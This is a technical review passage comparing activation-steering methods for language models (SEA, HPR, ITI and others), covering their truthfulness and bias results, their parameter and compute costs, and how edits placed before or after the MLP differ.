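The final two rows concern which tokens the activations come from. A causal model processes the prompt before it reaches the answer, so the activations at the prompt's tokens are identical for factual and hallucinated answers. Only the activations at the answer's tokens can differ, and an average over all tokens mostly reflects the prompt. SEA computes its projections from last-token activations only but applies them at every position.

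### Bias and the non-linear version

Qiu and colleagues also tested SEA on BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), a set of questions on eleven kinds of social bias. In the version they used, a short passage contains the answer, so "unknown" is always wrong and a model that relies on stereotypes will often contradict the passage. They computed new projections from BBQ's training questions.

The linear method barely helped, raising LLaMA-2-Chat-7B's accuracy from 43.0% to 43.8%. Plots of the activations suggested a reason, which is that no straight boundary separates the biased from the unbiased answers. Qiu and colleagues therefore passed each coordinate through a non-linear function φ, carried out the whole procedure on the transformed activations, and converted the result back. The best of the three functions they tried was

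$$\phi(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{z^2}{2b^2}\right)$$

where b is a setting. Accuracy rose to 56.2%, and the share of stereotypical answers on questions with an anti-stereotypical correct answer fell from 52.0% to 42.6%. Unlike the truthfulness gain, this one persisted in larger models, at 7.5 points for 13B and 12.2 for 70B.

Part of the improvement comes from the model answering more often. The 7B model chose "unknown" 19.6% of the time before the edit and 8.1% after it. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 54% to 61%. If that accuracy had stayed at 54%, answering more often would still have produced almost half of the 13-point gain.

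The non-linear version also damages other abilities. Accuracy fell from 22.8% to 14.9% on Natural Questions and from 57.8% to 51.9% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Scores on two mathematics tests and on MMLU fell by between one and two points. The linear edits for truthfulness and bias changed each of the five scores by less than a point.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the damage to φ, which loses information. The function above gives the same value for z and −z, so the sign can't be recovered. The nonlinear variant would therefore change the MLP outputs even if the projections did nothing. The reversed-projection test used the linear version, so it's unclear how much of the bias result comes from removing biased directions and how much from this distortion.

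### How far the projections transfer

Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, says SEA's main limitation is that it depends on its example data and edit locations. A direction with high covariance reflects whatever varied in the examples, which may not be the property one wants to change.

Two results fit this concern. When Qiu and colleagues computed one pair of projections from the pooled truthfulness and bias examples, the linear version's MC1 on TruthfulQA was 36.84, no better than without an edit. The non-linear version kept most of its gain on BBQ, at 54.4%. Truthfulness and bias apparently need different changes, much as style and truth did in the head edits of Shen and colleagues.

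The other result comes from Zhan and colleagues, who used SEA as a baseline on Llama-3-8B. They gave the model passages that contradict facts it has memorised and measured how well each method could make it answer from memory or from the passage. On one of the two datasets, linear SEA lowered the score for answering from memory from 19.0% to 12.8% and left the score for following the passage almost unchanged, at 69.8% compared with 69.4% without it. Their own method scored 32.6% for memory and 92.8% for the passage. SEA was designed for a different task, but the people who ran this test had no stake in it.

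### In-context vectors and the choice of MLP outputs

SEA edits MLP outputs mostly because an earlier method did. Qiu and colleagues write that they follow in-context vectors, a method by Liu, Xing and Zou (2023), and they built part of their code on that project. The usual way to teach a model a task without training is to put worked examples in the prompt. In-context vectors condense such examples into a vector and add it to the model's activations instead, so the examples no longer take up space in the prompt. SEA also learns from examples in advance, but it uses projections instead of an added vector.

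Qiu and colleagues give no further argument for editing MLP outputs, and they don't test the same edit on attention heads. The algorithm would allow it, since one could compute the two cross-covariance matrices from a head's 128 outputs and project those outputs. The experiment shows that editing MLP outputs can make a 7B model somewhat more truthful, but it doesn't show whether the same edit would work better or worse on heads. SEA's lead over ITI doesn't show this either, because the two methods differ in how they edit as well as where.

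### Rotating activations instead of shifting them

Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, observe that activations in the same layer have roughly the same length. A large offset breaks this pattern, and they argue that this is why strong steering produces gibberish. Their method (HPR) changes an activation's direction but keeps its length.

For each edited layer, HPR trains two small components on activations from true and false answers. One is a linear probe with weight vector θ and no constant term, so its boundary is a hyperplane through the origin. The other is a four-layer network that outputs an angle γ₁ between 0 and 180 degrees. It learns to predict the angle between a false answer's activation and that of its true counterpart, and to output zero for a true answer's activation.

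At run time, HPR leaves an activation a unchanged if the probe classifies it as true. Otherwise it reflects a across the hyperplane to get ȧ, and then uses the plane containing a and ȧ to rotate a by γ₁. With γ₂ for the angle between a and ȧ,

$$\dot a = \left(I - \frac{2\theta\theta^\top}{\theta^\top\theta}\right)a, \qquad \hat a = \frac{\dot a\,\sin\gamma_1 + a\,\sin(\gamma_2-\gamma_1)}{\sin\gamma_2}$$

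For example, let θ = (0, 1) and a = (3, −4), which lies on the false side. Its reflection is (3, 4). If the network predicts 90°, the result is (4, 3), which has length 5, the same as the original.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) shows that adding a vector and then restoring the original length is exactly a rotation if the strength is chosen for each activation to reach the same angle. In the example, adding 6.25 θ to a gives (3, 2.25), and stretching this to length 5 gives (4, 3) again. So HPR differs from a fixed offset in three ways: it restores the length, adapts the strength to each activation, and skips activations that already look truthful. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) likewise treats HPR as a single step on a sphere.

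HPR probably doesn't edit MLP outputs. Pham and Nguyen refer only to a layer's activations and plot their lengths across the model's transformer blocks, which suggests they mean the residual stream after each block. Rotating the residual stream changes far more than rotating one MLP's output would. HPR's results are therefore evidence about editing whole layers, and only indirect evidence about editing MLPs.

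HPR's TruthfulQA scores are much higher than SEA's. Applied to the five layers whose probes were most accurate, HPR raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's MC1 from 29.58 to 51.83 and its MC2 from 43.00 to 70.95. ITI reached 33.74 and 50.67 in the same tests. HPR also raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MC1 from 36.43 to 52.32. Its gain on Mistral-7B-Instruct, from 54.28 to 55.01, was well within the standard error of about 2.5 points.

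These scores aren't comparable with SEA's. Pham and Nguyen trained on 45% of TruthfulQA's questions and tested on a different half, while SEA's projections came from HaluEval. The unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat has an MC1 score of 29.58 in one paper and 36.96 in the other, so the set-up alone shifts MC1 three times as much as SEA does.

The angle predictor accounts for nearly all of HPR's gain. With reflection alone, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 30.07, about the same as without an edit, so moving an activation to the true side of the boundary was not enough. A network that predicted the whole difference between the false and true activations, with no constraint on length, reached only 33.74.

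HPR barely affects fluency. On ordinary Wikipedia text, Llama-2-7B-Chat's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, stayed at 13.7, while ITI raised it to 14.2 at its recommended strength and to 134 at a strength of 50. But HPR improved written answers much less than it improved MC1, which rose by 22 points. Pham and Nguyen measured how often a written answer had more word overlap with the true reference answers than with the false ones. HPR raised this share by about four points, from 38.4% to 42.3%, compared with 41.6% for ITI.

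## What each edit costs in parameters, search and inference time

A simple count of edits suggests that editing MLPs takes fewer resources than editing attention heads. A model with L layers and H heads per layer has one MLP per layer, so editing every MLP takes L edits, while editing every head takes L × H. For LLaMA-2-7B, that means 32 edits compared with 1,024.

One MLP edit can take many more numbers than one head edit, because an MLP output has 4,096 entries and a head's output has 128. The count of edits is correct, but it doesn't reflect this difference. It also doesn't separate the storage an edit needs, the computation needed to run it and the search needed to find where to make it.

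### Numbers to store

Suppose an edit to an activation with n entries takes n^p numbers. A scaling factor is one number whatever the size of the activation (p = 0), an offset takes n numbers (p = 1) and a full matrix takes n² (p = 2). Since a head's output has d/H entries, the totals for a whole model are

$$\text{MLPs: } L\,d^{\,p}, \qquad \text{heads: } L H\left(\frac{d}{H}\right)^{p} = L\,d^{\,p}\,H^{1-p}$$

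Heads therefore need H times as many numbers for scaling, equally many for offsets, and H times fewer for full matrices. For LLaMA-2-7B, this gives:

| Type of edit | All 32 MLPs | All 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling factor | 32 | 1,024 |
| Offset | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| Full matrix | 536,870,912 | 16,777,216 |

The O(L) argument holds only in the first row. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, developed an edit of this kind. It multiplies an activation h by a learned factor:

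$$h \leftarrow h\,(1 + \beta\alpha)$$

α is the factor learned for that place in the model, and the user sets β. Setting β to zero gives the original model, and changing the sign of β reverses the edit. One test uses prompts such as "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany?", where the model has to choose between Berlin and Paris. Training adjusts the factors so that the model favours the correct answer at β = 1 and the wrong one at β = −1. It also penalises changes to the probabilities of all other tokens and pushes most factors towards zero.

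In the basic version, every token position has its own scaling factors. GPT2-XL has 48 layers and a residual stream of width 1,600. For a 19-token prompt, scaling the stream after every layer takes 48 × 19 = 912 numbers. Adding offsets in the same places takes 1,459,200, because each offset has 1,600 numbers. Stoehr and colleagues mostly scaled the MLP outputs and combined attention outputs of a smaller model, but scaled single heads in two case studies.

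The small number of parameters has a price. On the capital-city task, Stoehr and colleagues scored how reliably an edit switches the answer in both directions, with 0 as the best possible score. On new prompts of the same form, scaling reached −1.57 and offsets reached −0.12. With differently worded prompts, both did badly, at −2.66 and −2.16. Factors tied to positions also work only for prompts of one length. A second version removes this restriction by computing each factor from the activation itself:

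$$\alpha = g \cdot \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

This version scored −0.30 on new prompts and −2.10 on reworded ones. But g is a vector as long as h, so the edit now takes as many numbers as an offset. In LLaMA-2-7B, that would be 131,072 numbers for all MLPs and the same for all heads. Even where heads need 32 times as many numbers as MLPs, the difference hardly matters, because 1,024 scaling factors take up about two kilobytes and the model takes up about 13 gigabytes.

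In most models, offsets for all heads take as many parameters as offsets for all MLPs, because a layer's concatenated head outputs are as long as the residual stream. Gemma-7B is one of a few exceptions. Its head outputs have 4,096 entries in total per layer and its residual stream has 3,072, so offsets for all heads take a third more parameters than offsets for all MLPs.

Head edits usually change only some of the heads, so they store fewer numbers than an edit to two MLPs. ITI edits 48 heads, which takes 48 × 128 = 6,144 numbers, as many as offsets for one and a half MLPs. LoFiT edits 32 heads, which takes 4,096 numbers, the same as for one MLP.

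The argument gives the wrong result for full matrices, because editing every head takes fewer parameters than editing every MLP. Matrices for all 1,024 heads contain as many numbers as the matrix for one MLP. At two bytes per number, they need 34 megabytes, while matrices for all 32 MLPs need 1.1 gigabytes, or 8% of the model's size. Heads need fewer parameters because the edit is more limited. A head's matrix can mix only that head's 128 entries, while an MLP's matrix can mix all 4,096. A matrix that could mix all the head outputs in a layer would be as large as the MLP's.

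An MLP matrix with a simple structure can also take much less space. SEA's two projections add up to the identity matrix plus P⁺ minus Q⁻, where P⁺ projects onto k⁺ directions and Q⁻ onto k⁻ directions. Storing those directions takes d(k⁺ + k⁻) numbers. With d = 4,096 and 100 directions of each kind, that's about 0.8 million numbers per layer, instead of 16.8 million for the full matrix. The reflection in HPR, which rotates activations, needs only one vector of 4,096 numbers. Pham and Nguyen considered giving every activation its own reflection, which would fit each one better, but rejected this because the matrices would take up too much GPU memory. They also avoided calculating exact rotations, which takes on the order of d³ operations, or 69 billion at this size.

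### Building offsets into the weights

A fixed offset needs almost no computation, whether it goes on an MLP or on heads. Let δ^h be the offset for head h, or zero if the edit leaves that head alone. The attention output of the layer becomes

$$a_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\,(z_i^h + \delta^h) = W_O\,[z_i^1; \dots; z_i^H] + b, \qquad b = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\,\delta^h$$

The vector b has d entries, whether the edit changes one head in the layer or all 32. It doesn't depend on the input, so it can be computed in advance and stored as a bias, a constant that the layer adds after multiplying by W_O. *Inference-Time Intervention* includes this derivation, and Li and colleagues published a version of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with the offsets built in. An offset on an MLP output becomes a bias after W_2 in the same way. Editing heads therefore adds at most L bias vectors at run time, as does editing MLPs.

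If the model already has these biases, the edit only changes their values and adds no computation. LLaMA models don't have them, so the edited model performs up to 4,096 extra additions per layer for each token, or 131,072 in total. That is about 0.002% of the roughly 6.6 billion multiplications LLaMA-2-7B needs per token.

Scaling factors and matrices can be merged into the model's existing weights. Replacing W_2 with MW_2 applies M to every MLP output, and replacing W_O^h with W_O^h M^h applies M^h to the output of head h. The new matrices have the same shape as the old ones, so the edited model has the same size and speed as the original.

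For a few heads, there is an even more compact way to store an offset. A head's attention weights add up to one, so adding δ to all of its values adds δ to its output:

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(v_j + \delta) = z_i + \delta$$

An attention head can be steered with a bias of 128 numbers on its value matrix, whereas a bias after W_O takes 4,096 numbers for each layer that contains a selected head. The value bias doesn't work with grouped-query attention, because several heads share the same values and the bias would shift all of them.

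An edit built into the model is harder to restrict to certain tokens or to adjust for different users. Adding the vectors separately avoids this and still takes only one addition per entry.

Zhengxuan Wu, a researcher at Stanford, criticises vague claims that steering takes little computation. In *On representation steering* (2025), he estimates that one offset in one layer of a 7B model adds about 0.0002% to the computation. But he argues that steering should be compared with an instruction in the prompt, which performed better in AxBench, a benchmark for making models mention a given concept. Prompting also adds little computation, which he estimates at well under 1% for a 400-token prompt once the whole text is a few thousand tokens long.

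This estimate is too low for LLaMA-2-7B, because Wu's formula counts only one key and one value of 64 numbers per layer. LLaMA-2-7B stores 32 keys and 32 values per layer, each with 128 numbers. Each prompt token therefore takes up 262,144 numbers in memory, twice as many as the offsets for all layers combined. A 400-token instruction also adds about 105 million multiplications, or 1.6%, to the computation for each token the model generates. Offsets need a small fraction of the memory and computation that an instruction does, but few users would notice the difference.

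### Why spectral editing needs extra computation

SEA adds computation at run time because it rescales the MLP outputs after projecting them. The projections alone would not, since they add up to a single matrix, M = P⁺ + P⁻, and one could replace W_2 with MW_2. But the rescaling factor for each coordinate, r_c, depends on the text, so no fixed weights can reproduce it. Computing r_c also requires both the original output m_t and the projected output Mm_t, so the model has to compute m_t as usual and then multiply it by M.

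That multiplication takes d² = 16.8 million operations per token in each edited layer. The rescaling adds only a few operations per coordinate, or roughly 16,000 per layer. Editing four layers increases LLaMA-2-7B's multiplications by about 1.0%, and editing 21 layers by 5.3%. In Qiu and colleagues' formulas, the two projections act separately, which doubles these figures to 2.0% and 10.7%. If the projections involve few directions, storing those directions instead of M avoids most of this computation. With 100 directions per projection, each layer needs about 1.6 million multiplications per token.

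The edit is also harder to apply during generation, because r_c depends on all tokens. These are all available when the model scores a finished answer, but during generation each new token changes r_c and therefore the correct edit for every earlier token. Following the formula exactly would mean recomputing the whole text in all later layers at every step. Keeping running sums and leaving the edits to earlier tokens unchanged avoids this, but the resulting edit is slightly different.

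An edit that depends on the input need not be expensive, though. *GrAInS* (2025) describes a method that adds a fixed vector and then restores the activation's original length:

$$\tilde h = (h + \lambda v)\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h + \lambda v \rVert}$$

The rescaling can't be built into the weights either, because the fraction is different for every activation. But it takes only about 12,000 multiplications per layer, which across all 32 layers of LLaMA-2-7B would be 0.006% of the model's multiplications per token. SEA takes more compute because of its matrix, and the rescaling matters mainly because it prevents the matrix from being merged into W_2.

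One way around this would be to average r_c over sample texts and use the result as a constant, so that the whole edit would fit into W_2. This might not work as well, and Qiu and colleagues didn't test it in their ablations.

### Measured running times

Qiu and colleagues measured how long LLaMA-2-Chat-7B takes per TruthfulQA sample. It took 4.90 seconds without an edit and 5.82 seconds with ITI. With SEA, it took 5.08 seconds for edits to four layers and 5.93 seconds for edits to 21.

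Editing four layers with SEA raises MC1 from 36.96 to 38.31 and makes inference 3.67% slower than with the original model. Editing 21 layers raises MC1 to 39.41 but makes inference 21% slower, which is slightly slower than ITI. Four layers are arguably the better choice, since they provide more than half of the gain for less than a fifth of the extra time. The introduction of the SEA paper reports the 39.41 score alongside the 3.67% slowdown, although the two figures come from different versions.

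Both versions of SEA take about 0.05 seconds longer per edited layer, so the added time grows in proportion to the number of edited layers. The slowdowns are almost twice the 2.0% and 10.7% predicted by counting operations with separate projections. The difference is probably because a GPU needs some time to start each operation, however small, and an edit inserts several small operations into every layer it changes.

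ITI's edit requires at most 0.002% more computation, but the measured time rose by 19%, so nearly all of the slowdown must come from the implementation. These timings therefore don't show that editing MLPs is faster than editing heads. With both methods implemented as efficiently as possible, ITI would run at the speed of the original model and the best version of SEA would be a few percent slower.

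Other measurements also vary widely. Pham and Nguyen ran ITI with its original code on Llama-2-7B-Chat and processed 2.06 samples per second, compared with 2.33 without an edit. *HeadEdit* (2026) compares several methods on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, including SADI-Head, which steers attention heads, and contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds an offset to the residual stream. The table gives all results as extra time over the unedited model and includes LoRA for comparison.

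| Measured by | Model | Edit | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | LLaMA-2-Chat-7B | ITI, heads | 19% |
| Qiu and colleagues | LLaMA-2-Chat-7B | SEA, 4 MLPs | 4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | LLaMA-2-Chat-7B | SEA, 21 MLPs | 21% |
| Qiu and colleagues | LLaMA-2-Chat-7B | LoRA | 3–5% |
| Pham and Nguyen | Llama-2-7B-Chat | ITI, heads | 13% |
| Pham and Nguyen | Llama-2-7B-Chat | HPR, 1, 5 or 10 layers | 7%, 18% or 35% |
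| Pham and Nguyen | Llama-2-7B-Chat | LoRA | 79% |
| *HeadEdit* | Three models, 3–4B | SADI-Head, heads | 2% |
| *HeadEdit* | Three models, 3–4B | CAA, residual stream | 0.4–1.4% |
| *HeadEdit* | Three models, 3–4B | LoRA | roughly 100% |

LoRA's inference speed depends on the implementation. Its additions to the weights are matrices, so one can merge them into the original weights and run the model at normal speed. *HeadEdit* attributes LoRA's halved speed to keeping them separate and says merging should largely remove the slowdown.

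The times per sample may also reflect the length of the answers, because an edit that makes a model write longer answers increases the time per sample even if the model produces each token as fast as before. The comparison in *HeadEdit* avoids this problem by having each model generate exactly 128 tokens per prompt, which makes it the cleanest of the three measurements. In that comparison, steering heads increased generation time by about 2%, even without building the edit into the weights.

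### The cost of choosing sites

There are about 129 million ways to choose 21 of 32 MLPs, and about 10⁸³ ways to choose 48 of 1,024 heads. Nobody can test every combination in either case, so most methods score each site and edit the highest-scoring ones. Having more heads than MLPs to choose from matters more with some scoring methods than with others.

Searching with probes takes about the same compute for heads as for MLPs. Running the model once on each example yields the activations of both. ITI's 5,918 question-answer pairs produce about 776 million numbers for the heads and would produce just as many for the MLPs. The probes also have the same total number of weights, since there are 1,024 head probes with 128 weights each or 32 MLP probes with 4,096 weights each. Methods that decompose matrices, as SEA does, need much less compute for heads, because decomposing an n × n matrix takes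 on the order of n³ operations. Doing this for all the heads in a layer would take about a thousandth of the operations that one MLP requires.

The O(LH) argument does hold if one tests sites one at a time, for example by switching off a single head and measuring how the answers change. Qiu and colleagues took about ten minutes to run TruthfulQA with the edited 7B model. At that speed, testing every MLP separately would take a little over five hours, and testing every head a week.

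Methods that need less compute can score all the heads together. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes an edit that influences which of several conflicting instructions a model follows. It selects heads by direct logit attribution, which multiplies each head's contribution by the model's final matrix to see which tokens it favours. This ignores what later layers do with the contribution. Calculating gradients backwards through the model accounts for those effects but takes more compute, and it led to about the same results. Choosing half of the heads at random was much worse and produced about 17 times as many collapsed outputs.

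*COMPASS* (2026), which aims to improve reasoning, saves work by searching for heads in two steps. It first compares groups of neighbouring layers on a development set, then picks eight heads from the best group, which lies near the end of the network. The choice of heads within that group also mattered, since steering eight random heads from the same layers left accuracy within a third of a point of the unedited model.

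Training the offsets makes the choice of heads less important. Going by the *LoFiT* results for random heads, someone who trains offsets could skip the search and still keep more than half of the gain.

SEA edits the last layers of the network, so one only has to choose how many layers to edit, from at most 32 options, rather than score individual sites. Calculating the projections for 21 layers took Qiu and colleagues two and a half minutes on one GPU, while training LoRA on the same 2,000 example pairs took almost 20 minutes. But they also had to choose K, the share of the covariance that the projections keep. One of their experiments combined four values of K with five layer counts. If each test run took ten minutes, these 20 combinations would take more than three hours, about 80 times as long as calculating the projections.

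Head edits have similar settings to tune, namely the number of heads and the strength of the edit. *Inference-Time Intervention in Large Language Models for Reliable Requirement Verification* (2025) reports that heads in different layers differed in sensitivity to the edit, even after ITI's adjustment for scale, and describes a version with a separate strength for each head. Separate strengths can make tuning much slower. Testing five strengths on each of 48 heads, one head at a time, takes 240 runs, while testing five shared strengths takes five.

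## How an edit before the MLP differs from one after it

Adding a fixed offset to a head takes about as much computation as adding one to an MLP output, but the effects differ because the head offset enters the residual stream before the MLP and the MLP-output offset enters after it. The head offset becomes part of the MLP's input and changes what the MLP computes, while the MLP-output offset goes straight to the next layer.

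### The same vector on both sides

Suppose an offset δ on head h adds the vector u = W_O^h δ to the stream. With x' for the stream before the MLP, and MLP(x') for the MLP's output including the normalisation of its input, the layer's output changes by

$$u + \big[\mathrm{MLP}(x'+u) - \mathrm{MLP}(x')\big] \;\approx\; u + J(x')\,u$$

Adding u to the MLP's output instead changes the layer's output by exactly u, so the two edits differ by the term in brackets, the MLP's response to u. The approximation holds for small u, and J(x') is the matrix of the MLP's partial derivatives at x'. Since J depends on x', the response varies from token to token even though u is constant.

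If we ignore normalisation, W_1(x' + u) = W_1x' + W_1u, so a head offset also adds a constant to the input of every hidden unit in the MLP. This makes some units easier to activate and others harder.

A toy layer shows the effect. The stream has two coordinates, and the MLP has one hidden unit with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x_1, x_2) = \big(0,\; 2\max(0,\, x_1 - 1)\big)$$

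The table shows the layer's output for three tokens, with and without the edit u = (2, 0).

| Stream before the MLP | No edit | u added after the MLP | u added before the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−4, 1) | (−4, 1) | (−2, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 5) | (5, 5) | (5, 9) |

Adding u after the MLP moves every output by (2, 0). Adding it before the MLP moves the outputs for the three tokens by (2, 0), (2, 2) and (2, 4), respectively. The hidden unit stays off for the first token, so the two edits have the same effect. For the second token, adding u before the MLP switches the unit on. The approximation with J leaves out this change because the unit's derivative is zero while it is off.

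The MLP can also cancel an edit made before it. If the hidden unit subtracted its activation from the first coordinate, so that MLP(x) = (−max(0, x₁ − 1), 0), the third token's output would be (1, 1) whether or not u was added before the MLP. Adding u after the MLP would still give (3, 1).

In models such as GPT-J, which run attention and the MLP in parallel, the same vector has the same effect in either place.

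### Directions a head can reach

An offset on a head in LLaMA-2-7B can change the 4,096-dimensional stream only within a 128-dimensional subspace, while an offset on an MLP output can point in any direction. If the ideal edit were a random direction, the closest direction a given head could write would typically be about 80° away, since the squared cosine would average 128/4,096. But the desired direction is hardly random. Heads with accurate truth probes already write different vectors for true and false answers, so their subspaces contain at least part of a truth-related direction.

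Editing more heads in the same layer increases the number of dimensions the edit can reach. Editing two heads can reach up to 256 dimensions, and editing all 32 can add any vector to the residual stream if W_O is invertible. ITI edits 48 heads, an average of 1.5 per layer, which can reach about 5% of the stream's dimensions.

The MLP's response to a head edit can fall outside the subspace the head can write to. If the head in the first toy layer can write only to the first coordinate, its edit still changes the second coordinate for two of the three tokens, because the hidden unit writes there. But no offset on this head could change the second coordinate alone, or change it by the same amount for every token, while an offset on the MLP output can do both.

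### Attention stays the same until the next layer

A layer computes its attention weights from the residual stream as it enters the layer, before any head has produced an output. Adding a fixed offset to a head's output therefore doesn't change the attention pattern of any head in that layer. The head still gathers the same information from the same tokens, and the edit adds a constant to the result. Changing which tokens a head attends to requires editing its queries or keys.

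Later layers do compute their queries and keys from the edited stream. Suppose that an offset shifts every token's query in a later head by b and every key by c. The score between tokens i and j becomes

$$(q_i + b)\cdot(k_j + c) = q_i\cdot k_j + b\cdot k_j + (q_i + b)\cdot c$$

The last term is the same for every j, so it cancels in the softmax. This leaves b · k_j, which moves attention towards tokens whose keys point in the direction of b. The cancellation is only approximate in LLaMA models, which encode position by rotating queries and keys. It also fails if the edit applies only to newly generated tokens, because the prompt's keys then don't change. The same is true of an offset on an earlier layer's MLP output.

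### Pre-MLP, post-MLP and post-block edits

In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask where an activation edit can best reproduce the effect of fine-tuning a model's weights. They distinguish three sites. A pre-MLP edit changes the MLP's input, usually through the attention output. A post-MLP edit changes the MLP's output, and a post-block edit changes the residual stream after the layer adds that output.

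Their argument is shortest for a simple MLP, W_2 σ(W_1x'). To first order, fine-tuning and a pre-MLP edit change its output by

$$\text{fine-tuning: } \Delta W_2\,\sigma(W_1x') + W_2 D\,\Delta W_1\,x', \qquad \text{pre-MLP edit: } W_2 D\,W_1 u$$

where D is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of σ for the current token. A pre-MLP edit can imitate a change to W_1 if W_1u is close to ΔW_1x'. It has nothing that corresponds to a change in W_2. A post-MLP edit is added to the output directly, so it can supply both terms.

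Adila and Cooper add in an earlier blog post, *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, that a pre-MLP edit cannot move the MLP's output outside the column space of W_2. This limit should rarely matter. In LLaMA-2-7B, for example, W_2 has 11,008 columns, which would normally span all 4,096 dimensions of the output.

The comparison also covers only the MLP's output. An edit u to the attention output also reaches the residual stream directly, so it changes the layer's output by about (I + J)u. If I + J is invertible, choosing a different u for each token could produce any small change in that output. The location of the edit matters when the edit is restricted, for example to one constant vector or to a single head.

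Edits after the MLP and after the block also differ only when the added vector depends on the activation at the site. The added vector is then Mm after the MLP and M(x' + m) after the block, where m is the MLP's output and x' is the residual stream before m is added.

Take a stream with one coordinate and an MLP that outputs max(0, x'). For two tokens with x' = 1 and x' = −1, the MLP outputs are 1 and 0, and the layer's outputs are 2 and −1. Doubling the MLP's output changes the layer's output by 1 for the first token and 0 for the second. A linear post-block edit can only produce changes of 2β and −β. The best choice, β = 0.4, gives 0.8 and −0.4, which leaves a squared error of 20% of the desired change. Adila and colleagues prove a general formula for this error:

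$$\sum_i \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}\,\sin^2\theta_i$$

Here the s_i are the singular values of the matrix of desired changes, which has one column per token. The θ_i are the angles between the patterns of those changes across tokens and the patterns the stream provides. In the example, the patterns are (1, 0) and (2, −1), and sin²θ is 0.2.

Post-block edits can also do things that linear post-MLP edits cannot. If W_2 is zero, for example, the MLP outputs zero for every token, so an edit computed from its output must be the same for every token. Each site allows some edits that the other doesn't, but Adila and colleagues favour post-block edits, arguing that these come close to post-MLP edits as long as the MLP doesn't greatly change which tokens resemble each other.

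They also found that MLP outputs in a small Llama model were 40 to 70% of the size of the layer's output, and concluded that post-MLP steering misses the rest of what fine-tuning changes. That doesn't follow for offsets, because the size of the MLP's output is a poor guide to how large a change one can add to it.

### Accuracy of trained edits

To test the post-block site, Adila and colleagues trained a small network after every layer. Each network compresses the stream to eight numbers, expands them and adds the result to the stream. Average accuracy across six tests of common sense, reading, mathematics and nested-list calculations was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, while training about 0.04% as many parameters. LoRA used roughly ten times as many parameters as the small networks, and was less accurate than they were on two 1B models but more accurate on Qwen 3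 4B.

ReFT, an earlier method that also trains activation edits, scored 2.8 to 10.9 points below full fine-tuning with the same number of parameters. This isn't good evidence about where the edit should be made, because the blog post classifies ReFT as a post-MLP method while the later paper says it edits the residual stream. ReFT also edited only selected prompt tokens. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't separate the effect of the edit's location from the effect of editing every layer.

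A second experiment comes closer to comparing offsets before and after the MLP. It compares LoFiT's offsets on all heads with one constant vector trained after each layer, which is equivalent to an offset on each MLP output. The table gives the average accuracy over the six tests.

| Model | Offsets on all heads | One vector after each layer | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.6 | 54.3 | 56.9 |
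| Gemma-3-1B | 46.3 | 46.1 | 50.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 71.3 | 70.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7 | 68.2 | 69.6 |

The largest difference comes mainly from one test, Winogrande, where the 8B model scored 48.7 with head offsets and 86.6 with vectors after each layer. Winogrande offers two answers per question, so guessing would score about 50, which suggests that training with head offsets failed. On the other five tests, the vectors led by an average of only 1.5 points.

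One reason to expect similar results when every layer is edited is that the two methods add their vectors at almost the same points. For example, only layer 11's attention separates an offset after layer 10 from an offset on the heads of layer 11. The choice of site should matter more when only a few layers or heads are edited. None of the six tests measures truthfulness.

### Why pre-MLP edits may fail in some models

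In a later blog post, Adila relates pre-MLP edits to examples in the prompt. Information from other tokens can enter a position only through attention. If adding examples C to the prompt changes a layer's attention output from Attn(x) to Attn(C, x), then adding the difference by hand has exactly the same effect on that layer:

$$u = \mathrm{Attn}(C, x) - \mathrm{Attn}(x)$$

The difference varies between tokens, so a fixed offset can only approximate it. Still, this suggests that attention outputs are a natural place to imitate the effect of examples.

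Adila found that models respond very differently to edits to their attention outputs. She measured how these outputs differed between base models and versions fine-tuned on Winogrande, then added the difference to the base model in one layer at a time, at various strengths. Editing many of Llama's layers, especially the middle ones, moved its predictions towards those of the fine-tuned model. In Gemma, the edit had almost no effect in any layer after the first. The corresponding edit to Gemma's MLP outputs did work in the middle layers, so Adila concluded that something inside Gemma's MLPs blocks the attention edit.

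The cause of the difference between Gemma and Llama is unknown. The first guess was the activation function, since Gemma uses GELU and Llama uses SiLU, and a function that flattens out too soon would weaken the MLP's response. But the terms that scale this response were similar in size in both models.

Gemma's MLPs might cancel the edit, as in the second toy layer. The experiment doesn't show that they do, because it added different vectors at the two sites. Fine-tuning may instead have changed Gemma's MLP outputs in a more useful way than its attention outputs. Adila also edited the whole attention output and didn't check whether single heads behave the same way. She describes the post as less rigorous than the paper.

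### One vector tested at several points

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) added the same vector before and after an MLP. They used reinforcement learning to train vectors that make a model better at mathematics. Each training run produced one constant vector, which they added to the residual stream after a chosen layer. On six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 14.3% without a vector, 36.9% with a vector added after the second-to-last layer, and 43.8% after full fine-tuning.

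That vector normally passes through the whole last layer. When Sinii and colleagues inserted it between the last layer's attention and its MLP, it kept more than half of its accuracy gain. When they inserted it after the MLP, accuracy fell to roughly what a vector trained for that position achieves. The vector therefore worked partly by changing token scores directly and partly through the last MLP.

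Attention patterns contributed little. Adding the vector to the input of a single value matrix closed the gap between skipping attention and using the full path. Like a head offset, this edit adds a constant vector to the residual stream whatever the attention pattern is.

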